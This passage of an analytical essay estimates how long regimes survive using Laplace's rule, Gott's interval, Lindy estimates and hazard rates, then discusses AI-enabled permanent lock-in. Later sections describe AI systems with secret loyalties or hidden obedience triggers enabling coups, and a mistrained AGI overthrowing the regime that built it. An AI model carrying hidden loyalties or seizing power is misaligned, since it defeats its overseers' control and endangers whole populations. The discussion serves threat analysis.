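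### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown share of black and white balls. Someone draws a ball n times, putting it back after each draw, and every ball is white. Laplace wanted to know the probability that the next ball is black.

He assumed that every possible share of black balls, p, was equally likely at the start. The chance of n white balls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. The chance of n + 1 white balls in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next ball is white, so the chance that it is black is

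1/(n + 2)

For a regime, each year is a draw, and a black ball means the regime ends. A regime that has survived five years has a 1 in 7 (14%) chance of ending in the next year. Its chance of lasting at least m more years is 6/(6 + m), so its median remaining life is six years.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. As the philosopher John Norton recounts, Laplace took history to go back five thousand years, or about 1.8 million sunrises, and gave odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Like the regime forecast, which leaves out everything historians know about regimes, this calculation leaves out everything astronomers know about the sun.

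Another difficulty is that Laplace's rule applies to separate draws, but time is continuous, so the forecast depends on the time step chosen. With yearly steps, a brand-new regime has a 50% chance of falling in its first year. With monthly steps, it has a 50% chance of falling in its first month and only 1 chance in 13 of surviving the year. The choice matters much less once a regime has lasted a few years. For the five-year-old regime, the chance of ending within a year is 14.3% with yearly steps and 16.4% with monthly ones, and it approaches 1 in 6 as the steps get shorter. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modification to correct the problem.

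The 50% starting probability is also far too high for most regimes. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events for this reason, and recommends choosing a lower starting probability based on reference classes or common sense.

The rule can also be too pessimistic about the very long run, because it gives no chance that something never ends. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that does. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* discusses it and its variants. It can be derived by starting with a 50% chance that the regime can never fall and spreading the other 50% evenly over Laplace's possible values of p. After five years of survival, the chance that the regime ends next year is then 1 in 49, and the chance that it never ends is 6 in 7. Five quiet years don't justify concluding that a government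 will probably last forever. Almost all of that confidence comes from the 50% assumed at the start, and five years of survival can't show that the assumption is wrong.

### Gott's interval

In 1969, J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's existence. The Wall would last another 24 years if a quarter of its existence had passed, and another two years and eight months if three-quarters had. It came down 20 years later, within his range.

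Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which estimated that the human species would last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total. The name refers to Copernicus's discovery that the Earth has no special place in the solar system. Gott applied the idea to time, arguing that observers should not expect to be at a special time unless they have evidence that they are.

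Let t be the regime's present age and T its total lifespan. If we observe the regime at a random moment in its lifespan, t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 1/40 and 39/40.

- If t is 1/40 of T, the remaining 39/40 is 39 times the present age.
- If t is 39/40 of T, the remaining 1/40 is 1/39 of the present age.

The remaining life of something t years old therefore lies between t/39 and 39t years with 95% probability. For a five-year-old regime, that is between about 47 days and 195 years. The chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). This chance is 1/2 when Y is 1, so the regime's median remaining life is five years.

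Gott tested the interval on events in progress on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that of the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway, 40 had closed, all within their intervals. *Marisol* had been running for 7 days and lasted another 10, and *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within their intervals.

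He also checked the 313 heads of state and government who were in power that day. The interval was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided, a success rate of 94.6%, almost exactly what he had predicted.

### Why the tests are easy to pass

These results are less impressive than they look, because the test mainly confirms that 27 May 1993 was a typical day. If new leaders come to power at a steady rate, about 2.5% of those in office on a random day will be in the first fortieth of their time in power and about 2.5% will be in the last fortieth. The interval will then be right for about 95% of them, whether their risk of losing power rises, falls or stays the same over time.

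The interval works even for people, whose hazard rate rises steeply with age. Gott calculated from worldwide tables that it would be right for 96% of the people alive in 1993. When he was 46, his own interval ran from 1.2 to 1,806 more years.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that such intervals are so wide that they cannot be wrong. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott predicted that it would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. Anyone could have guessed a similar range without any analysis. Caves, a physicist, proposed a harder test, which used his colleagues' dogs to check the probabilities inside the interval.

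Gott's rule gives every dog a 50% chance of reaching twice its present age. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs, six of which were over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age at the time. Gott told Physics World that the bet was biased against his theory, and added, "I don't do bets." Caves reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

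Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. Caves agrees that the rule works for the whole group, but Gott's predictions were about individual things whose ages he knew. Once the age is known, the relevant evidence is how long other things lasted after reaching that age.

Suppose the autocratic regimes in the previous section all have a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, and new ones begin at a steady rate. Of all the regimes in power on a random day, exactly half will last at least as long as they already have, as Gott's rule predicts. But 78% of the five-year-old regimes will do so, and only 8% of the fifty-year-old ones. The rule is right about the whole group because its errors for young and old regimes cancel out.

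Gott had a second argument that does use the age. He first gives every order of magnitude equal weight, so a lifespan of 10 to 100 years is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000. This makes the probability density of a lifespan T proportional to 1/T. He then multiplies by another 1/T, because a longer life contains more moments at which he might have observed it, and each is therefore less likely. The resulting density is proportional to 1/T², which is a Pareto distribution whose survival function has an exponent of 1.

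Caves objects that long-lived things are also more likely to be in progress when somebody looks. Accounting for this multiplies the density by T, which cancels Gott's second step. The forecaster is left with the original expectations, minus the lifespans the present age has ruled out. Gott replies that finding something in progress doesn't reveal its typical lifespan, so someone who knows nothing about that lifespan should still start from 1/T. He cites an example from the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland, in which an astronaut lands on a planet of geysers and finds a clock beside each one showing how long it has been erupting. With no other information, it seems reasonable to expect a geyser that has erupted for ten years to outlast one that has erupted for ten minutes.

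The dispute matters less for regimes than for geysers. Caves accepts the rule when a forecaster can't identify any relevant timescale, but he points out that human institutions usually have one. For example, their leaders and supporters change over about a generation. Gott acknowledges that estimates based on past lifespans may be more accurate, and a forecaster who knows how long hundreds of other regimes lasted has more to go on than a regime's current age.

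The rule can also contradict itself. Brian Weatherson's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) shows this with two plays, and the argument also works for two regimes. Suppose one is 50 years old and the other is five. Gott's rule gives the younger regime a 50% chance of lasting another five years. The period in which both have existed is also five years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance that both last another five years. So if the younger regime survives, the older one is certain to survive too. But the rule gives the older regime only a 91% chance when applied to it alone.

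Commenters replied that the rule applies only when nothing else is known, whereas the joint period is by definition made up of two other events. Weatherson answered that if knowing an event's definition disqualifies it, the rule almost never applies. At the least, a forecaster who applies the rule to several regimes and their alliances cannot expect the answers to be consistent with one another.

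Even Gott would not apply the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Likewise, if people ask about a regime's lifespan because it has just taken power, they are not observing it at a random time.

### The Lindy estimate

The Lindy estimate of something's remaining life is its present age. For the five-year-old regime this is five years, the same as Gott's median, but the justification need not assume that we are observing the regime at a random moment. If past regimes of this kind follow a Pareto curve with exponent 1, their median remaining life at age five is five years.

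Ord shows that the Lindy estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low for any distribution of lifespans, if people make it at every age. Such an estimate can still be very inaccurate. Suppose every regime lasts exactly 40 years. At age five, the Lindy estimate is five more years, but the regime has 35 left. At age 35, the estimate is 35 more years, but the regime has five left. Over a regime's whole life, half of the estimates are too low and half are too high. They are wrong by 20 years on average, whereas anyone who knew how long these regimes last could make a perfect forecast.

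The median remaining life on the true survival curve is also equally likely to be too high or too low, and Ord points out that no other estimate has a smaller average error. The Lindy estimate matches this median at every age only when the true curve is a Pareto curve with exponent 1.

Other exponents give different forecasts. With exponent 2, where the mean remaining life equals the present age, the five-year-old regime's median remaining life is about two years. With exponent 1/2, as in the random-walk model, it is 15 years. To support forecasting from age, Gott cites Bienen and van de Walle's larger study of 2,256 world leaders, in which time in power was again the best predictor. But time in power can be the best predictor without the remaining time equalling the time already served, and results for rulers may not hold for regimes.

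### Forecasting from a reference class

Additional data can narrow a forecast, as Gott showed with Bill Clinton's presidency. Clinton had been president for 127 days when Gott's paper appeared. That figure alone gave a 95% interval of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of 40 earlier presidents, Gott narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. When he also accounted for the two-term limit and the past frequency of deaths, resignations and re-elections, the interval became 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared.

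For a five-year-old autocratic regime, the natural reference class is the 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues identified, which had a hazard rate of about 5% a year. Using empires as the reference class would give a far longer forecast, because their mean lifespan was 298 years.

| Method | Chance of ending within a year | Median remaining life | Chance of lasting another century |
|---|---|---|---|
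| Laplace's rule, yearly steps | 14% | 6 years | 5.7% |
| Gott's rule, or the Lindy estimate with exponent 1 | 17% | 5 years | 4.8% |
| Constant hazard, autocratic regimes | 5% | 14 years | 0.6% |
| Constant hazard, monarchies | 2% | 34 years | 13% |
| Constant hazard, empires | 0.3% | 207 years | 71% |

Compared with the autocracy data, Laplace's and Gott's rules give a regime too low a chance of surviving the next year and too high a chance of surviving the next century. They spread probability over a very wide range of lifespans because they use no information about how long regimes usually last.

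The two constant-hazard forecasts for autocracies and empires differ so much mainly because they count different events. The fall of Iran's monarchy in 1979, for example, ended a regime but not the Iranian state. The median of 207 years could be a reasonable forecast of how long a newly founded empire will exist, but it is a poor forecast of how long the group that now governs it will stay in power.

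Among autocracies, the type of regime tells us much more about how long a regime will last than its having survived five years. A regime with a hazard rate of 5% a year has a 78% chance of surviving five years, compared with 90% for one with a rate of 2%. Since both are likely to survive that long, reaching age five barely helps to tell them apart. The regime with the lower rate is about 20 times as likely to reach age 100, so surviving that long is strong evidence of a low hazard rate.

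For a five-year-old autocracy, the forecaster can therefore start from a rate of 5% a year, then raise it for a military regime or lower it for a monarchy. The rate may also need to be somewhat higher for the next few years, because young regimes seem more fragile. The regime's current condition could easily matter more than any of this. Caves makes the same point about plays and periodicals, whose attendance figures or accounts are better evidence than their age.

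### Forecasts for thousands of years

A forecaster can check a survival curve against hundreds of completed lifespans when forecasting a few decades ahead. But a forecast over thousands of years depends almost entirely on the shape the forecaster assumes for the curve's tail, the part that describes exceptionally long lives.

The table compares five possible tails for the five-year-old regime.

| Assumed curve | Another 1,000 years | Another 10,000 years |
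|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1/2 | 7% | 2% |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Constant hazard, mean life 298 years | 3.5% | About 3 in 10¹⁵ |
| Constant hazard, 5% a year | Less than 1 in 10²¹ | Practically zero |

The regime's chance of lasting another 1,000 years is seven times as high under the constant-hazard curve with a mean of 298 years as under the Pareto curve with exponent 1. The curves cross at about 1,750 years, and the chance of lasting another 10,000 years is almost 200 billion times as high under the Pareto curve. The gap becomes so large because the constant hazard divides the chance of survival by about 29 every millennium, while the Pareto chance falls only by a factor of about ten between 1,000 and 10,000 years.

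Historical data can't show which curve is right over so long a span. Only about five of Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted more than 1,000 years. No state has lasted 10,000 years, because there were no states that long ago.

Gott's rule gives the journal *Nature*, which had lasted 123 years by 1993, a 20% chance of publishing for another 492. Caves calculates that the chance is about 0.03% under a constant hazard with a mean of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime. If the hazard rate falls with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule implies, he gets 2.9%. All three curves are compatible with the journal's having lasted 123 years.

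The same problem arises in the search for extraterrestrial technology. Balbi and Grimaldi assume that signals can last for anything from one year to a billion years. Their 95% upper limit for the lifespan of a signal we detect is close to a billion years if every order of magnitude is equally likely, but the limit is 20 years if mean remaining life equals present age. We have never detected a signal, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed curve.

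Even a small doubt about the curve can greatly change a long forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% probability to a constant hazard with a mean of 298 years and 1% to the Pareto curve with exponent 1. The chance that the regime lasts another 10,000 years is then about 5 in a million. That is nearly two billion times the chance under the constant hazard alone, and almost all of it comes from the Pareto curve. Very small probabilities of extreme survival are therefore hard to take literally unless the forecaster can justify near-certainty about the curve.

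### The hazard rate a very long life requires

It is more useful to choose a lifespan and calculate the hazard rate it requires. An institution has an even chance of surviving a given period if its hazard over that period adds up to 0.693. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years therefore requires an average hazard rate of 0.693/1,000, or 0.069% a year. For 10,000 years, the rate is 0.0069% a year.

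The recorded rate for autocracies is 72 times too high for the first of these targets and about 720 times too high for the second. Monarchies, at 2% a year, would need a rate 29 times lower to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. The Benedictine abbeys came much closer, at 0.18% a year, although they were not governments.

These are averages, so a high hazard rate early on has to be offset by a lower one later. An even chance of reaching 1,000 years allows a cumulative hazard of 0.693. A regime with a 5% annual hazard rate for its first ten years uses 0.5 of that, so its rate would have to average about 0.02% a year over the remaining 990.

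It is hard to verify a claim that a new kind of regime has a low hazard rate. Engineers face a similar difficulty with equipment that has never failed, which Ord notes is called the problem of zero-failure data. A record without failures limits how high the risk could plausibly be, but it does not show that the risk is zero.

Suppose researchers follow a group of regimes for N regime-years in total, where one regime-year is one regime observed for one year, and none of them falls. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of seeing no failures is

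e^(−hN)

Researchers who see no failures in N regime-years can be 95% confident that the hazard rate is below about 3/N, because a rate that high would have only about a 5% chance of producing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred regime-years without a failure, for example, would show only that the rate is probably below 3% a year.

| Target: an even chance of lasting | Hazard rate needed | Failure-free regime-years needed to establish it |
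|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.69% a year | About 430 |
| 1,000 years | 0.069% a year | About 4,300 |
| 10,000 years | 0.0069% a year | About 43,000 |

Establishing the rate for 10,000 years would take about 43,000 regime-years without a single failure, more than nine times the 4,587 years of autocratic rule that Geddes and colleagues recorded. Fifty regimes of the new kind would need about 860 years to accumulate that total. If one of them fell, the total needed would rise to about 68,000 regime-years.

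The five-year-old regime's own record is almost no help. With 95% confidence, five years of survival rule out only yearly chances of ending that are higher than about 45%. This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the rule of three is accurate only for longer records.

Even 43,000 regime-years without a failure might not be enough, because the calculation assumes that the regimes face separate risks. The monasteries and communist regimes that fell together faced shared ones. Fifty regimes with the same weakness could all survive for centuries and then fall together, so their record would be much weaker evidence than the record of 50 independent regimes.

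The calculation also assumes that the hazard rate does not change with age. Researchers could reach 43,000 regime-years by watching 860 regimes for 50 years each, but their data would cover only the first 50 years of a regime's life and would not show a rate that rose after a century. There will be too few regime-years for many centuries to confirm a forecast that a regime will last 10,000 years, so anyone who makes one will have to argue from the causes of failure the regime still faces.

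## Which causes of failure AI could remove, and which it could add

People who think an AI-backed regime could last for thousands of years usually argue that AI could prevent most of what ended past regimes, such as disputed successions and coups. How much longer a regime would last depends on the causes of failure AI can't prevent and on any new ones it adds.

### Adding up the causes

In this invented example, four competing risks add up to a hazard rate of 3% a year.

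| Cause | Before AI | AI cuts the first three by 90% | AI removes the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Coups | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Revolt | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0 |
| Foreign defeat | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total yearly hazard | 3% | 0.75% | 0.5% |
| Median remaining life | 23 years | 92 years | 139 years |
| Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.06% | 0.7% |

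Cutting the first three causes by 90% quadruples the median remaining life. Removing them completely adds only another 47 years, because the 0.5% annual risk of foreign defeat remains. That risk is about seven times too high for an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

The effect of removing one cause depends on which others remain. If AI prevented only foreign defeat, the median regime lifespan would rise from 23 years to 28. If the other three causes had already been removed, preventing foreign defeat would leave nothing on the list that could end the regime. A technology could therefore make little difference to how long today's regimes last and still be necessary for lock-in.

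The calculation also holds only if preventing coups leaves the risk of foreign defeat unchanged. It may not, because the regimes most prone to coups may also be the easiest to invade. Suppose half of all new regimes are weak, with yearly hazards of 4% from coups and 1% from foreign defeat, and half are strong, with yearly hazards of 0.75% from coups and 0.25% from foreign defeat. Weak regimes fall sooner, so strong ones account for five-sixths of the regime-years on record, and the recorded hazard from foreign defeat is 0.375% a year. If AI prevented coups in new regimes, a forecaster using that figure would predict a median life of 185 years. The true median would be 129 years, because more weak regimes would survive long enough for a foreign army to defeat them.

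### Caplan on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He was writing about totalitarian regimes such as Stalin's, and thought ordinary authoritarian rule had already proved durable. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less repressive after Stalin and Mao died. In *What the Future Holds*, a Bet On It post with extracts from the chapter, Caplan asks whether totalitarianism's short life in these countries was "inherent or accidental".

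Caplan leans towards seeing communism's end as accidental. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were better. He concludes that these systems ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, not because the systems could no longer be sustained.

Those leaders had often seen that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep future leaders from learning this by cutting itself off, as Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals, who might eventually remove it at little risk to themselves. Isolation therefore reduces the hazard from succession but increases the hazard from foreign defeat.

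Caplan expected that better surveillance would do little to prolong totalitarian rule. After Stalin, the Soviet regime kept the public afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the greater danger to the regime came from party members who hid their doubts. He thought brain scans, genetic screening or drugs might deal with such members, and that extending leaders' lives could make succession rare. He mentions AI only in a footnote, as a possible route to world government.

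Later writers give surveillance more weight. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists it among the changes that could help a totalitarian regime persist, and Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* adds technologies of persuasion and control. 80,000 Hours also thinks machine learning may improve lie detection, which would help a regime find Caplan's hidden sceptics. Suppose a regime screens 1,000 officials, 20 of them sceptics, with a test that is right 95% of the time. The test would catch 19 sceptics and wrongly flag 49 loyal officials. The remaining sceptic might still become leader, and a loyal official who passes at 30 could have changed his mind by 54, Mikhail Gorbachev's age when he became leader of the Soviet Union. Repeated testing would help, but only if the people who run the tests also stay loyal.

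In Caplan's examples, succession also changes what a regime does more often than it ends the regime. He dates the end of Chinese totalitarianism to the years after Mao's death in 1976, but the Communist Party has been in power since 1949. Leaders' natural deaths have rarely brought down regimes, so the 1% for succession in the invented example is probably too high if it means the party losing power, though it could be too low if it means the party abandoning its founder's goals.

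### An artificial enforcer

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve goals as well as governments. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarizes it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He imagines a dominant world power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

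1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the country itself, or the state's military and police robots might obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. They would also stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
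4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check whether the working versions have kept their goals as they learned. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or side with a coup or revolt. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI would gradually remove this need, and that the resulting states could be more stable than any before them.

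The third and fourth steps deal with succession. A copied AGI does not die, so nobody has to choose an heir who might have different ideas. MacAskill gives the example of a Stalin who uploads his mind, or trains an AGI to imitate him closely, and then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime might also be able to design its citizens' preferences so that they support it, and it would then need little surveillance.

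MacAskill cares more about whether values last than about whether a particular regime does. If a government fell but its successor used the same AGI to enforce the same constitution, he would count that as persistence. Estimates of how long regimes last are therefore only indirect evidence about how long their goals would last.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill suggests that a government might first secure itself for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, so it would not need to start with a hazard rate near zero. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed an object needs to leave a planet without falling back.

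Doubling the secure period each time is not enough for lock-in. A regime with a 10% chance of falling in every period will almost certainly fall eventually, however long the periods become. If that chance instead starts at 10% and halves from one period to the next, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

| Periods completed | Years in power | Survival if the risk per period stays at 10% | Survival if it halves each period |
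|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

If each period is twice as long as the last and the risk per period stays at 10%, the yearly hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to the regime's age, as it does under a Pareto curve. The regime's prospects are extraordinary by historical standards, but it is certain to end eventually. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, the yearly hazard falls roughly with the square of age, and about 81% of such regimes never end. A regime therefore has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk per period keeps falling, even as the periods get longer.

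MacAskill argues that a civilization that had already discovered nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology, and that advanced AI could help it predict epidemics and droughts and avoid mistakes. These protections might arrive late, though. He also expects AGI to compress the development of many new technologies into a few years or decades, so a regime would have to survive unusually rapid change before new discoveries became rare.

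His historical example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived in recognizable form for more than 200 years and might shape an AGI-enforced order. It shows that a founding document can help values persist. But France's 1791 constitution lasted only about a year, and any estimate of how often constitutions endure should include it too.

### Whether copied goals stay the same

The economist Robin Hanson challenged an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 response on Overcoming Bias to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that immortality neither keeps values stable nor enables anyone to take over the world. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change a great deal. Software also "rots", even though it can be copied forever. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI rapidly becoming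 more capable than everyone else combined, which he doubts will happen.

Organizations are weaker evidence for Hanson than he suggests. They change partly because members die or leave and their replacements want something else, and an unchanging AGI would remove that source of change. His point about software is harder to answer. A stored program stays the same, but it can stop working because the machines and other programs around it have changed. Likewise, an AGI stored for 300 years would still have the right goals, but its understanding of the world would be 300 years out of date.

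The fourth step in MacAskill's summary is supposed to deal with this by letting the working AGI learn while the original checks it. But the original would have to judge cases its makers never imagined. Suppose the constitution protects "citizens", and people later create digital minds. If the original AGI and the updated one disagree about whether a digital mind is a citizen, comparing their weights won't show whose interpretation is correct. The regime could always follow the original and risk becoming obsolete, as organizations do when they cannot adapt, or follow the updated version and risk letting its goals drift.

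Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, concedes part of the objection. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The technical support he cites there is a set of informal notes by Riedel, who later helped write the fuller 2022 argument.

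Neither side has tested these claims on a system that enforced a constitution for decades. The lock-in argument is more convincing about storing a goal than about applying it to new situations. Exact copies and backups could plausibly preserve a goal for a very long time, but an institution whose goals are supposed to persist also needs them to keep leading to the same decisions, and it is uncertain whether they would.

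### Foreign defeat

An obedient AI police force does nothing to stop a stronger army. In the invented example, AI removes three of the four causes of failure, leaving only foreign defeat. AI could raise or lower that risk.

MacAskill suggests two ways to reduce it. Technology might permanently favour defenders, so that even weak states could hold their territory, though he acknowledges that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. Countries might also sign treaties and build their armies' AI systems to obey those treaties, if each side could inspect the other's systems closely enough to trust them.

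He also argues that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could turn a small lead into a decisive one. This would increase the risk of defeat for every country except the leader. If the yearly hazard of foreign defeat rose from 0.5% to 1%, the regime that had eliminated succession crises, coups and revolts would have a median remaining life of 69 years instead of 139.

Caplan, however, says in the footnote on AI in Bostrom and Cirkovic that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country to achieve a breakthrough could monopolize it long enough to subjugate the rest. If he is right, an AI-backed regime would still face rivals with similar AI. The case for lock-in therefore depends on either a leader that keeps its lead until no independent rival remains or a technology that protects every defender.

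### Seizure by an insider

An AI system that protects a ruler from his army could also help someone else replace him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three dangers: AI workers could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI workers could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI capable of helping them seize power.

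The first makes it easier for a head of government to become a dictator, but it may make his rule more secure afterwards. The second and third could threaten a dictator already in power. Suppose an engineer secretly trains a regime's police robots to obey him when he gives a particular signal. The robots would pass every ordinary test of loyalty, so the ruler might not learn of the problem until the day of the coup.

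Such a plot could also involve far fewer people. If 20 officers plan a coup and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody talks is 12%, compared with 81% for two engineers. A regime could require several teams to approve any change to its AI systems, but each extra team would give more people access to those systems.

A government that relies on a company's AI could also lose power to that company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a privately developed AGI that becomes powerful enough to govern. If it obeys the chief executive, he could rule alone. Even if it is supposed to obey the company's normal decision-making process, he might outwit the board, make a deal with its members or ignore them.

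An insider's takeover would count as the end of a regime if the new ruler came from a different group and governed by different rules, but the surveillance and robots could keep working as before. AI might therefore make dictatorship last longer in a country without making any particular dictator or ruling group safer.

### Disobedience and shared flaws

The lock-in argument assumes an AGI with exactly the goal its makers intended. If training gives it a slightly different goal, the third and fourth steps will preserve that one just as faithfully, because every backup will contain the same mistake and the original will approve it. MacAskill thinks an AI that took power from humans would probably build its own civilization. That would end the human regime, but the AI's goals could still be locked in.

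Shared flaws also change how enforcers disobey. Suppose each of 100,000 soldiers independently has a 10% chance of refusing an order to fire on a crowd. About 10,000 refuse, and the other 90,000 can still carry out the order. If 100,000 robots run identical copies of one AI system and face the same situation, there might instead be a 10% chance that they all refuse. Over 20 independent crises, the chance of at least one complete refusal would be 88%. Real soldiers influence one another, so their refusals can spread too, but they differ in beliefs and experience.

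Backups have the same limitation. If a regime keeps three copies of its system, each with an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% yearly chance that a war or a faulty update ruins every copy at once, the total yearly risk is about 0.1%, and another hundred copies would barely reduce it. At that rate, the median time until every copy is lost is about 690 years.

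The regime could use several different AI systems, so that a flaw in one would be less likely to affect the others. But it would then have to make each system loyal and decide which to believe when they disagree. Compared with using one system everywhere, this would lower the risk of total failure but make small acts of disobedience more common.

### Chips and electricity

Police officers can work through a power cut for a few days, but an AI system needs constant electricity and new chips to replace those that fail. If a country that imports its chips faces an embargo and 15% of its chips fail each year, it will have 44% left after five years. It might keep the police and army running by shutting down less important services, but it would have little capacity to spare in a crisis.

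Making everything at home would remove the threat of an embargo, but the country would need its own mines, factories and power stations, and enough skilled people or robots to run them. It would also face Caplan's problem of isolation in a new form, since a country that stops trading and sharing research may end up with worse AI than its neighbours. The people who run the chip factories and power stations would gain influence, because the regime could not enforce its orders without them.

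### Temporary and permanent risks

Any new causes of failure that AI adds would reduce the benefit of those it removes. In the invented example, AI reduced the yearly hazard from 3% to 0.75%. Adding 0.5 percentage points from new causes would lower the median remaining life from 92 years to 55, and adding 2.25 points would cancel the whole gain.

How long a risk lasts matters more for lock-in than how large it is at first. If there is a 20% chance that an AGI's original goals are so wrong that it overthrows the regime that built it within ten years, and no risk from any cause after that, the regime has an 80% chance of lasting forever. If the AGI instead works perfectly at first, but a hazard of 0.01% a year never goes away, the regime has a 99% chance of surviving its first century and a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but it is certain to fall eventually.

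Mistakes in an AGI's original goals might be mainly an early risk if they are likely to show up soon after it takes charge. Seizure by insiders and dependence on electricity look like more permanent risks, since a regime always needs someone or something to maintain its systems. An AGI could take over the maintenance, which would remove the insiders but increase the damage from any flaw in the AGI.

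### What a belief in lock-in does to a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure might give lock-in a 10% probability, meaning a 10% chance that the hazard rate falls fast enough for its total over all future time to be close to zero. The table combines different probabilities of lock-in with a constant hazard of 0.75% a year if lock-in fails.

| Further years | No chance of lock-in | 1% chance | 10% chance |
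|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 48% | 53% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 1% | 10% |

The belief makes little difference to the forecast for the next century. After 1,000 years, it accounts for almost all of the chance of survival, which then stays at about 10%. If the total future hazard under lock-in were 0.1 instead of almost zero, the long-run chance would be about 9%.

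That 10% comes entirely from the argument about causes, not from survival data, so it is only as reliable as the forecaster's judgement of each step. Suppose lock-in requires five conditions: the AGI has the right goals, it keeps them, no insider seizes it, chips and power never run out, and no foreign rival defeats the regime. If each condition has a 63% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 10%. At 80% each, it is 33%, and at 40% each, it is 1%. People who disagree moderately about the individual steps can therefore disagree widely about the regime's chance of lasting 10,000 years.

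Published estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events. Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000. His figure fell to 3% if genetic screening became cheap and parents could use it freely, and rose to 10% if governments regulated it extensively. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, but describes his 5% as the probability of "perpetual totalitarianism". If a regime has a constant hazard and an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 10,000, so much of the disagreement could come from whether the regime has to last 1,000 years or for ever.

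A regime's survival would raise a forecaster's credence in lock-in only slowly. If an AI-backed regime survived for 50 years, a forecaster who began with a credence of 10% should move to about 14%, since a regime with a hazard of 0.75% a year would have had a 69% chance of surviving that long anyway. The credence would reach 50% after about 290 years of survival.

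## Where the comparison with past institutions breaks down

A forecast from past lifespans assumes that the causes of failure stay the same. It also assumes, for example, that a calendar year carries about as much risk now as in ancient Egypt, that regimes fail independently of one another, and that every regime has neighbours who might conquer it. If AI makes one of these assumptions false, the forecast could be too short, too long or much less certain than it looks.

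### A newcomer has passed no test

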